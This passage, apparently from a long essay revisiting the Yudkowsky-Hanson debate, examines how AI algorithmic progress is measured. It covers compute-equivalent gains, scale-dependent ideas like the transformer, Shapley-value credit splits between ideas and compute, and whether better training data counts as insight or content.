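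Another objection is that Byrnes relies on Gundlach and colleagues, who tested only a handful of changes, while labs have made dozens. Gundlach replied that the newer changes fall outside the years the paper covers. The reader who raised the objection estimated that one untested change, the Muon optimizer, cuts compute by a factor of about 2 by itself. When Wen and colleagues tested Muon against a well-tuned AdamW, they found a factor of about 1.3 for small models and 1.1 for larger ones. A long list of untested ideas may therefore save much less compute than it seems.

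As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73, and OpenAI's original training run in 2019 cost about $43,000. Byrnes splits the difference of roughly 600 times as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
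| Engineering for the chips | 2.5 |

The 600-fold fall in price overstates the contribution of human ingenuity because it includes gains from hardware. In Byrnes's breakdown, the fall without hardware is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, and learning methods alone account for less than 1.3-fold a year. But Byrnes chose the factors so that they would multiply to 600, and offers them only as a plausible story.

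In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) broke down the cost of an earlier reproduction of GPT-2, $672 in 2024, in much the same way. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 10, and better data and fewer repeated passes over it accounted for about 3. The remaining factor of a little over 2 was attributed to keeping the chips busier, though Gundlach warned that the underlying figures could be off by a factor of four.

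Gundlach also looked at a public contest to train a small GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Its records suggest that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. That makes a factor of 28 over seven years, well above Byrnes's 5, even though the contest keeps the data and the model size the same. But contestants can tune everything for that one model and target, and the contest's founder doubts that some of the tricks would work on larger models.

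Byrnes cares about this because he wants to know whether people who start on a new approach quickly get close to the best it can do, or need thousands of person-years of improvements to get there. If his numbers are right, the transformer was one big step and people needed relatively little cleverness afterward. He thinks that makes a sudden jump more likely if someone finds the next big step, which is close to Yudkowsky's position in 2008. He doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence, and it mostly fails if the core method has improved by a factor of hundreds since 2018.

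### The estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a far higher estimate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses benchmark scores instead of loss. For each score level, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The weighted average across levels is a drop of about 60 times a year, and the median is 16 times.

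The main objection is that the method is very unstable. Each line is based on only a few models, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot. Ho mentions in Epoch AI's newsletter that such lines sometimes imply absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar calculation only as a sanity check on its main estimate, and also gets a very wide range. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was more cautious, at 20 times with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

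The number also measures something different from what Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. It measures the rate of catching up, or how quickly people can use less compute to reach a level somebody has already reached. They can do this partly by distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, although nobody could have made DistilBERT without the teacher.

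Newer models are also more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind, and many use more compute when they answer, which isn't counted as training compute. So a rate of 60 times a year wouldn't mean that researchers' insights alone accounted for it. Ho's best guess for all improvements in methods and data, including later stages of training, was about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

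### What the measure leaves out

Many useful ideas save little or no compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and the newer learning-rate schedules make training more stable as well as slightly reducing the compute it needs. A lab running thousands of chips for weeks may care more about keeping the run from collapsing than about a 9 percent saving in compute. Flash Attention reorganizes a transformer's calculations so that the chip moves less data. It cuts time and energy but leaves the number of FLOP about the same, so it gains nothing by this measure.

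Methods for long texts can even score below 1. According to Byrnes, the original transformer could in principle handle a text of any length, but long texts needed so much memory that the chips would have sat almost idle. A 2019 design used much less memory but did somewhat worse on texts of the same length, and later designs recovered most of that loss. On short texts, the 2019 design looks like a step backward, although it made long texts practical. Gundlach and colleagues used sequences of only 128 tokens, so their experiments were very unlikely to detect this kind of benefit.

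Instruction training, which teaches a model to carry out a request instead of continuing the text, poses a similar problem. It makes the model much more useful without reducing the compute needed to train it to a given loss. One of Byrnes's readers replied that researchers could still measure such changes with benchmarks, since a small model with the extra training can match a bigger one without it.

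Researchers have tried to measure the compute saved by reasoning models, which labs train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Amodei left this training out of his multipliers and treated it as a new kind of scaling. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much more ordinary training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's models at different amounts of compute and read off the point where it reached o1's score. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute. Across several models and three science and math tests, they estimated a gain of roughly 10 times.

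This might make reasoning training a bigger idea than the transformer, at least on these tests. But the estimate for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times and depended on a guess about which model was developed from which. For Claude, only about half of the gain came from the training, and the rest came from letting the model write 10 to 20 times as much before answering. That extra writing saves training compute but uses more compute every time somebody uses the model. The gain also depends on the task. OpenAI reportedly found hardly any improvement in personal writing, where the compute-equivalent gain would be close to 1.

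Ho and Berg add that some of the hypothetical training runs in their comparison could never take place because there isn't enough text for them. The definition has a more extreme version of this problem when an old method levels off before it reaches what the new one can do. No amount of compute then makes them equal, so the gain is undefined. Newton's calculus would have been hard to score because enough extra arithmetic could have solved some problems without it, but no amount could have solved others.

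## Why credit cannot be cleanly divided between ideas and compute

People who score the debate often ask what share of AI's progress came from better ideas and what share came from bigger computers. The question has no clear answer because some ideas, called scale-dependent, cut the compute needed by a much larger factor in a large training run than in a small one. The transformer seems to be one of them. If every idea cut compute by a fixed factor, an idea that cut it by a factor of 10 would add one order of magnitude for everybody, and a scorer could compare that with the orders of magnitude that came from buying chips.

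### How a gain can grow with compute

A new method's compute-equivalent gain is a function of compute, f(C). It is constant if the old and new methods improve at the same rate as they get more compute. Suppose they don't, and the part of the loss that training can remove falls like this:

Old method: L = a·C^(−0.075)

New method: L = b·C^(−0.1)

To find the gain, take a run of C FLOP with the old method and work out how much compute, C_new, the new method needs to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

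b·C_new^(−0.1) = a·C^(−0.075), so C_new = k·C^0.75

where k is a constant. The gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute:

f(C) = C/C_new = C^0.25/k

Multiplying C by 10,000 therefore multiplies the gain by 10,000^0.25, which is 10. If the new method needs 10 times less compute than an old-method run of 10^18 FLOP, then without any improvement it needs 100 times less than an old-method run of 10^22 FLOP.

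The gain is proportional to C^(1 − old exponent/new exponent), so it stays the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal.

### Why the order of counting matters

A hypothetical lab trains a model with an old method and 10^18 FLOP. Some years later, it trains another with a new method and 10^22 FLOP. One way to measure its progress in a single unit is to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match the second model.

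| What the lab changes | Old-method compute needed to match it | Orders of magnitude added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^18 | 0 |
| Only the method | 10^19.33 | 1.33 |
| Only the compute | 10^22 | 4 |
| Both | 10^24.67 | 6.67 |

The new method alone adds 1.33 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the 1 a reader might expect from a gain of 10. This is because a lab that spends the full 10^18 FLOP on the new method reaches a lower loss than before, and at that loss the gain is already about 21.

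The gains from making each change alone add up to 5.33, but making both changes adds 6.67. The extra 1.33 exists only because the lab had both the idea and the compute. If a scorer counts the idea first, the idea adds 1.33 out of 6.67, or 20 percent of the progress. If the scorer counts the compute first, the idea adds 2.67, or 40 percent. Two scorers who agree on every number in the table can therefore differ by a factor of two in how much credit they give the idea.

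The usual compromise is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what several partners earned together. It averages what each partner adds on joining, across every order in which they could have joined. With only two partners, the idea and compute, there are two orders, so the idea gets the average of 20 and 40 percent, or 30 percent. The shares always add up to 100 percent, and the rule treats the partners alike. But it divides the joint part by convention, so the 30 percent isn't an empirical finding about what the idea contributed.

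Of the other two figures, the 20 percent measures what the idea was worth to a lab that had only the original compute, and the 40 percent measures what the later lab would lose without it. The 20 percent is more relevant to Yudkowsky's team in a basement, which can't buy 10,000 times more compute. The 40 percent is the relevant figure for how much today's models depend on a few insights. A scale-dependent idea can therefore be good evidence that deep insights matter but poor evidence that a team in a basement could succeed.

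*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of the same problem. Researchers often assume that capability is A × C, where A is the quality of the methods and C is compute. The paper considers min(A, C) × C instead, where min(A, C) is the smaller of the two. Better methods then help only if there is enough compute to use them.

Suppose methods (A) and compute (C) both start at 10, and capability starts at 100. Raising only A to 1,000 changes nothing, because C is still 10. Raising only C to 1,000 brings capability to 10,000, and raising both brings it to a million. On a logarithmic scale, a scorer who counts methods first gives them none of the credit for the combined gain, while one who counts them last gives them half. This example isn't fitted to data, but it shows how much two honest accounts can differ.

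### The published split

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide credit for language models' progress from 2012 to 2023 between compute and algorithms. They attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to compute and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. They took the method from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, which attributed 25 to 70 percent of the gains in image recognition to algorithms.

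The range for language models is wide mainly because the share credited to algorithms depends on which two models one compares. Algorithms account for about 41 percent of the progress between a 2012 recurrent network (an older design that reads text one token at a time) and a 2016 LSTM, 5 percent between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019, and 19 percent between the 2012 network and GPT-3. "Compute" here includes both bigger models and more training text.

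These figures aren't suited to settling the old debate in Hanson's favor. Algorithms got only 21 percent of the credit for progress from the 2016 LSTM to the 2018 transformer, even though a new architecture replaced the old one in that step. The formula behind the split has no term for architecture, so it counts the arrival of the transformer as two years of average progress.

The split also depends on the unit of measurement. On a logarithmic scale, the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms and the million-fold growth in compute would give algorithms 42 percent of the credit, slightly more than the top of the Shapley range. The Shapley calculation instead measures how much each factor improved the model's predictions, and equal multiples of effective compute don't always improve predictions equally.

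Ho and colleagues' preferred formula also assumes the point in question, because it multiplies the effective size of every model, tiny or huge, by the same amount each year. They also tried three versions in which the exponents could differ, and these predicted the data almost as well. They warned that recent ideas might bring little or no benefit to much smaller models, and said they had no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

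### Transformers against LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues tested scale dependence directly, to see whether it could explain the gains that their ablations had missed.

They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar size, on the same web text. Each run used 40 tokens per parameter, enough that no model would stop before reaching its best loss for the compute. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, trying eight values at each of eleven sizes. Then they subtracted 1.9 from every loss, as an estimate of the part that no model can remove, and fitted a power law to the best results.

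The remaining loss fell as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the transformer. By the formula above, the transformer's gain grows roughly as C^0.28, close to the made-up example. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, and on the fitted curves it rises to about 25 at a loss of 4.4. The Retro Transformer, with its four older parts, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. So the small improvements since 2017 seem to help by about the same factor at any size.

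The other scale-dependent change they studied was the switch from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute to Chinchilla's. They estimated its effect without running experiments. Assuming that the Chinchilla law was true, they calculated the loss of a model that followed Kaplan's advice, then how much less compute Chinchilla's division would have needed to reach the same loss. By their formula, the two rules are almost equally good at 10^19 FLOP, which is within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. Chinchilla's rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 18 at 10^24. A lab that compared the rules only at 10^19 would have concluded that the correction didn't matter.

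Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the budget of a leading model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a gain of 352 times from replacing LSTMs with transformers and 3.7 times from the corrected scaling rule. Adding mixtures of experts and the small improvements brings the total to 3,360 times, with most of the gain coming from the first two changes. This total is much closer to Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 times than the gain estimated from the ablations was. The 2023 budget looks low, because GPT-3 used over 20 times as much in 2020. The same curves would give an even bigger gain for the very largest models.

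But the figure of 3,360 is an extrapolation to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 65,000 times the compute used by the largest transformer in the experiments, which was about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Over that distance, a small error in the exponents can greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

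They also changed the gap without holding any measured loss fixed, and got values from 17 to 2.16 million. That second test is too harsh, because it also changes the observed losses. Still, 485 to 35,860 is a wide range, and the experiments give good reason to think the slopes could be wrong. Better settings for the LSTM, for instance, might make its curve steeper. There is fairly good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but only weak evidence for the figure of 352.

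Researchers disagree about whether ideas can change the exponents much. Hestness and colleagues saw no such change in 2017. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general mechanisms fix the exponents for all current large language models, and that data and design details affect only the constants in front. If they are right, gains within this family of models don't depend on scale, and a scorer can divide the credit logarithmically without worrying about the order. Liu and Gore allow that other families could have better exponents, so the LSTM could belong to a family with worse ones.

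*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports changes of slope among transformers too. The largest came from growing the model during training, for example by passing the text through the same layers more times as training goes on. A 7.4-billion-parameter model in the paper matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of tests with about 20 times less compute, and the savings increased with scale. The factor of 20 probably includes other improvements made since 2020, so the change of slope is the more relevant result, though it is harder to confirm without very large runs.

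### Steady progress without new ideas

If a gain grows with compute, an old idea can look like a continuing series of new ones. Suppose the lab in the example stops doing research after adopting the new method and only increases its compute by a factor of 4.2 every year, about the rate for leading models. Its gain over the old method would still rise by about 61 percent a year.

Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise the same. Two correct measurements of these models give different rates of progress, depending on the baseline. The gain over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, while the gain over an ordinary modern transformer stays at a factor of 2.

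A rate of algorithmic progress is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline and how much compute the models used. A gain that rises smoothly for eight years could come from many small discoveries, which is roughly what Hanson expected, or from one idea in 2017 and a growing budget for chips. Most estimates tie the improvement to time, and compute has grown over the same period, so the two explanations look very similar in the data.

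*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research group Forethought in August 2026, estimates how quickly methods would have improved if compute hadn't grown. Between 2017 and 2025, the efficiency of the methods doubled about every 7 months with the actual growth in compute, but would have doubled about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Even the slower rate came almost entirely from the switch to the transformer, so a count starting just after that switch would show far less progress. These estimates use figures from the first version of the Gundlach paper, which were higher than the current ones.

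Forethought also thinks that these figures may understate scale dependence, because they include mixtures of experts as a constant factor of 2. Tian and colleagues measured their gain of more than 7x in runs of about 10^22 FLOP, and another group estimated a gain of 20x at 10^20 FLOP. The two groups disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that the advantage over an ordinary transformer grows with compute.

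Measuring what models can do, rather than their loss, would be a useful check on this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many benchmarks into a single measure of capability, but it couldn't test for scale dependence because its starting models didn't cover a wide enough range of compute.

Selection bias makes the historical record even harder to interpret. Whitfill simulated its effect using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues and an invented rate of progress of 45 percent a year. When labs with better methods tended to train on more data (a correlation of 0.5), the standard analysis gave an estimate of only 16.5 percent a year. When they tended to train on less (a correlation of −0.5), the estimate was 93 percent.

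The exact numbers depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much labs differ, and nobody knows which correlation is closer to the truth. Besides experiments, Whitfill suggests looking for events that changed labs' compute budgets for reasons unrelated to the quality of their methods.

### Why small experiments can miss large gains

In the example, the new method's gain is a factor of 10 at 10^18 FLOP but only 1.8 at 10^15. The gain disappears at 10^14, and below that the new method is worse. A researcher who tested it at 10^15 FLOP would have trouble telling the gain from the effect of a tuning mistake, because Wen and colleagues found that a bad learning rate alone can make a difference of a factor of 2.

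The difference in loss is even less impressive. The new method's removable loss is about 6 percent lower when both methods get 10^15 FLOP, and 37 percent lower when both get 10^22. The idea is the same, but only the second result would lead anyone to call it a breakthrough.

An idea can also solve a problem that small models don't have, as residual connections did. Multi-query attention, a more recent example, saves memory by letting different parts of a transformer share what they store about earlier tokens. Josephson (2025) explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that in 2019 researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a great concern, so its value wasn't obvious. As models grew, it became an important part of several large ones, including Google's PaLM. It made generating a token about 12 times faster in the original tests, but it didn't reduce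 training compute, so its compute-equivalent gain was about 1.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley, Josephson and colleagues, 2025) sorts seven well-known ideas by whether their main benefit appears only with a lot of compute. Using the original papers, it estimates gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixtures of experts and about 5 to 7 times for sparse attention, and classes all three as compute-dependent. The ideas it classes as independent of compute had gains of less than 2 times.

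In a test on a model of about 50 million parameters, multi-query attention had a gain of 0.67 and sparse attention 0.52, where a gain below 1 means training became less efficient. In a model of about 110 million parameters, the gains were 0.93 and 0.96. The smaller losses fit the idea that the benefits of both techniques come with scale, but neither technique improved efficiency at either size.

The test is weak evidence in other ways too. It covers only two model sizes, and the published figures are not quite consistent. In the larger model, both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's own definition. The gain from three ideas that supposedly don't depend on compute also changed with size, from 3.5 in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one. If that decline continued, these ideas would depend on scale too, but they would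 help less as models grew.

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, objected that researchers can find a scale-dependent idea without running a huge experiment, by testing it at several small sizes and extrapolating. He also noted that progress hadn't slowed even though few labs can afford experiments at the largest scale. Josephson replied that an experiment the leading labs call small now uses dozens or hundreds of top chips, far more than most researchers could have used a few years ago.

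The transformer supports Davidson's view. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the smaller of the two models in the original 2017 paper used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and did at least as well at translation as a rival that had used 7.7 × 10^19. Small experiments can miss large gains, but this gain of more than 20 times was already visible in a run about 90,000 times smaller than GPT-3's. The experiment probably did make the transformer look like only a very good translation method, when it was useful for much more.

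### Compute as a way of finding ideas

Researchers use compute to find ideas as well as to apply them, so some of the credit for an idea may belong to the compute they used to test it.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 ideas used in training two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in the papers that introduced them. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute. Many of these were ways to do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole model to show that they worked.

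For the rest, the compute used to develop each idea rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Cheaper chips account for only part of that, because compute per dollar rose by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more on each successful idea. If the trend continued, a typical idea in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP to develop, about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

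The older ideas often took little compute to develop. All the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and every model in it was trained on one machine with eight chips. About half of the 36 ideas could still have been developed if nobody had been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half if nobody had been allowed more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

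One machine was enough to demonstrate what may be the largest idea in modern AI, and thousands of groups could have afforded the compute. This is the best evidence in the record for Yudkowsky's small-team scenario. But such a team couldn't have built GPT-3 on that machine, and according to the scaling experiments, most of the idea's value appeared only in much larger runs.

Barnett's figures also cover only the experiments that researchers reported. They leave out a possibly very large amount of compute used for failed attempts, earlier work that an idea built on, and later tests at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. On the other hand, people who have plenty of compute don't try very hard to save it, so some of the 36 ideas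 could have been developed with less.

Economists would like to know whether researchers and compute can replace each other in AI research. If so, a lab with few chips could compensate with more or cleverer people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this from data on AI labs and got opposite answers from two models. In the basic model, compute and labor were strong substitutes. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they were strong complements, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra compute. The data were too limited to choose between the models.

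Large runs may also make good ideas easier to recognize. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. In a large run, even a badly built version would beat an LSTM by so much that its inventor could hardly overlook it. A researcher with a lot of compute can see a promising idea win, and so needs less of the judgment it takes to pick that idea out of noisy results. If so, compute partly replaced the kind of insight that Yudkowsky thought would be decisive.

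Cunningham and colleagues suggest that growing compute may also have determined which ideas people looked for. Researchers found methods that work best in enormous runs while labs were building enormous computers. With less compute, they would have had little reason to look for those methods and no way to confirm that they worked. They might have looked harder for ideas that get more out of small runs, as some university labs do now. In that case, less compute would have led to different ideas rather than just smaller gains from the same ones, and nobody knows how good those ideas would have been.

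## Whether better training data counts as insight or content

Published accounts usually divide AI progress between compute and algorithms, with no separate category for what Hanson calls content. Ho and colleagues counted more training text as compute and cleaner training text as better algorithms. A scorer who uses their figures therefore gives no separate credit to what people have written, although Hanson thought content was most of what makes a mind powerful.

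### What Cyc's failure ruled out

Hanson's clearest bet on content was Cyc, a database of hand-typed common-sense facts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a 2008 passage in which he relayed what Cyc's creator, Douglas Lenat, had learned from earlier work. Lenat concluded that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, so people have to enter knowledge by hand until a system knows enough to read and ask questions for itself. Hanson expected that if Lenat was even roughly right, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats.

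Yudkowsky proposed testing any such system by replacing all its English names with random strings and seeing what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as well. Cyc might still be able to count, but he thought it would contain no knowledge of the real world. The database stores "Bob works as an engineer" as only three linked symbols, without a human reader's knowledge of what an engineer is.

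Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. It now has about 25 million statements, and the leading AI systems don't need them. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little information, or have it in the wrong format (page 496 of the debate book).

Both problems turned out to matter. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or about 12,000 for every statement in Cyc, and nobody had to translate them into logic. A language model also starts out in something like Yudkowsky's test, because it receives each token as an arbitrary number and has to learn from the text how the tokens relate.

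Cyc's failure is good evidence against typing in knowledge by hand before a system can learn. It is much weaker evidence about whether a system needs an enormous amount of knowledge, and language models suggest that it does.

At Jane Street, Hanson imagined giving some people better-designed brains and leaving them in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He thought ordinary people would still outcompete them because of everything civilization has accumulated (p. 449). Yudkowsky had just argued that people can accumulate this only because of how their brains are designed, and that animals without the design "aren't really in the running" (p. 448). Language models fit both remarks. A transformer has no knowledge until it is trained on text, and an LSTM learns less from the same text. Comparing the two contributions requires changing the design and the text separately.

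### Old recipes and new text

Patel and Han did this in an experiment that the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, which is a fully open model. Each recipe included the architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule.

The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its pages were selected with a classifier, a program trained to predict which text would improve a model.

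Patel and Han trained models with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Comparing the models by loss would have been unfair, because a model tends to do best on text that resembles its own training data.

At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

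At a slightly smaller budget, they also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text collection. They then fitted a formula in which each recipe and each text collection adds a fixed number of points to the score. It explained 88 percent of the variance in scores, so most of the benefit of a newer recipe didn't depend on newer text, or the other way around. The other 12 percent includes noise, since they trained each combination only once.

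Patel and Han also measured the change from the old recipe on old text to the new recipe on new text, and got 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. That is less than the 44 times you get by multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. Effects that add up in benchmark points don't have to multiply in compute.

The order of counting therefore matters here too. If a scorer credits the better text first, the text gets a factor of 12 out of the total of 15, which leaves a factor of only 1.25 for the recipes. If the scorer credits the recipes first, the text still gets a factor of about 4. On a logarithmic scale, the text's share is 92 percent in the first order and 52 percent in the second, so it is more than half either way. The Shapley value is the average of the two, 72 percent.

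Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. They think model research mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping huge runs stable and within memory limits. Experiments on small models would miss nearly all of that, and Patel and Han's largest runs used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3.

The gain from better data could also shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a lot, while a large model may be able to learn from a large amount of mostly mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a lab might have to repeat the same text dozens of times in a large run, which works worse than using a bigger collection of lower average quality.

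The choice of test also matters. One of the collections, the Pile, includes medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. Models trained on it did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because patents don't help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking could easily be different on a programming test. So the factor of 12 measures the gain from better text on one kind of test, at one small scale.

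The experiment also left out synthetic data, reinforcement learning and data from paid experts, and it covers no years after 2025. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026.

### Data progress under another name

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, had expected this kind of result. He argued in 2025 that forecasters mistake much of the progress in data for algorithmic progress, because they credit algorithms with any gains that compute doesn't explain.

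Millidge points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model, is vastly better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture. That comparison is at most suggestive, because Qwen3's developers also used more text, which takes more compute. Millidge also proposed a cleaner test, training models with an old recipe and a new one, each on old and new data, using the same compute, and bet heavily that the data would matter more. Patel and Han later ran a very similar experiment. Millidge made the bet before that experiment, but it was about leading models and the experiment used tiny ones.

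Ho largely accepts the argument. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency grew 10 times a year, his best guess, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't look nearly that different. He thinks better data accounts for most of the gap and that scale-dependent ideas also matter. He adds that models had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent ideas do. But he isn't sure this explanation fits the measurements, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found extremely fast progress.

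Part of the trouble may be that the studies measure different things. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better data probably improves benchmark scores and practical usefulness but not general text prediction. If so, a study based on loss could miss most of what data contributed, while one based on benchmarks could exaggerate it. Labs choose some of their data to resemble the tests, and training on exam-style questions may not help with much else.

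### Sorting the work on data

People do several very different things to training data. For each one, a scorer needs to know who supplied the knowledge and how widely it applies.

The training text itself is content. Someone worked out how to weld a pipe or prove a theorem and wrote it down, and collecting that page as training data adds nothing to that knowledge.

A filter that selects training text is a method. Knowing which pages are good training material makes many subjects easier for a model to learn, and developers can reuse the filter for the next model. They can also build it without knowing anything about welding. Such a filter fits Yudkowsky's 2008 definition quite well.

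Choosing how much of each kind of text to use is a method too, but a less impressive one. 1a3orn calls it "mildly druidical knowledge", such as knowing whether 5 or 15 percent of the text should be code. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could probably make many of these data improvements just by testing them. If an insight requires understanding why an idea is good, much of this work wouldn't count.

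Data from paid experts is the closest thing today to Cyc. Labs pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers. One supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Epoch AI. Millidge compared this work to the era of expert systems, when programmers tried to write down specialists' rules one field at a time. Most of this data is content, since people supply the knowledge and much of it is narrow. But the experts write examples instead of rules, and the model has to generalize from them. If examples from medicine also make the model better at biology, some of the credit belongs to the learning method.

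Distillation is a general method for copying content into a small model from a large one, which got most of that content from people. Ho points out that distillation lets a lab reach an existing level of ability more cheaply but not go beyond the best model it already has. Distillation supports Hanson's prediction that AI systems would share content.

Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, is harder to classify. If a model rewrites an encyclopedia as a textbook, the knowledge is still human content in a more useful form. If it writes a thousand attempts at a math problem and a program keeps the correct ones, the result can include solutions that no person wrote, which come from a method and a lot of compute.

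The total changes a lot depending on whether a scorer counts text selection as insight or content. The table shows the share of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, that goes to methods. It uses the Shapley split for Patel and Han, and Byrnes's rough breakdown of nanochat without the hardware savings.

| How the scorer counts better text selection | Patel and Han | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| As content | 28% | 55% |
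| Half as content, half as a method | 64% | 77% |
| As a method | 100% | 100% |

The last row seems closest to the truth for these two cases. Most of Patel and Han's collections are selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. The later ones are much bigger, but that probably didn't matter. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText has. So the gain came mostly from choosing better pages from what people had already written. Byrnes's figure also mainly reflects selection, since nanochat uses a carefully chosen set of educational pages.

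Content may still have contributed. Every model in both comparisons trained on human writing, so the comparisons can show how much it helps to choose that writing well, but not how much the writing itself helps. Counting selection as a method also doesn't make it one deep insight. Several groups improved the collections over six years, which looks more like the work of Hanson's community of builders than like one discovery.

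One team can also get far ahead even when content is essential. Hanson expected content to take many people a long time to build up. For text, many people had already done that work and put it online, where a small team can download Common Crawl as easily as a large company can. Expert data fits his argument better, because a lab has to pay for it and can keep it private. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's data-related spending, including the environments in which models practice tasks, in the billions of dollars, which a small team couldn't match.

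### Games with and without human examples

A language model cannot be built without human writing. Games allow something closer to Hanson's thought experiment about the forest, because a program can learn by playing against itself.

Yudkowsky emphasized AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* responds with two harder games, StarCraft II and Dota 2. Players must act in real time and can see only part of the map, so these games are more like the real world than Go is. 1a3orn wrote that neither DeepMind's StarCraft agents nor OpenAI's Dota agents could train without starting from human data, and counted this as "an iota of evidence" for a view like Hanson's.

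This is right about StarCraft. DeepMind first trained its system, AlphaStar, to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent, according to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021). The agents then improved by playing one another in a league, and DeepMind (2019) confirmed that all the agents that started the league had been trained on human games.

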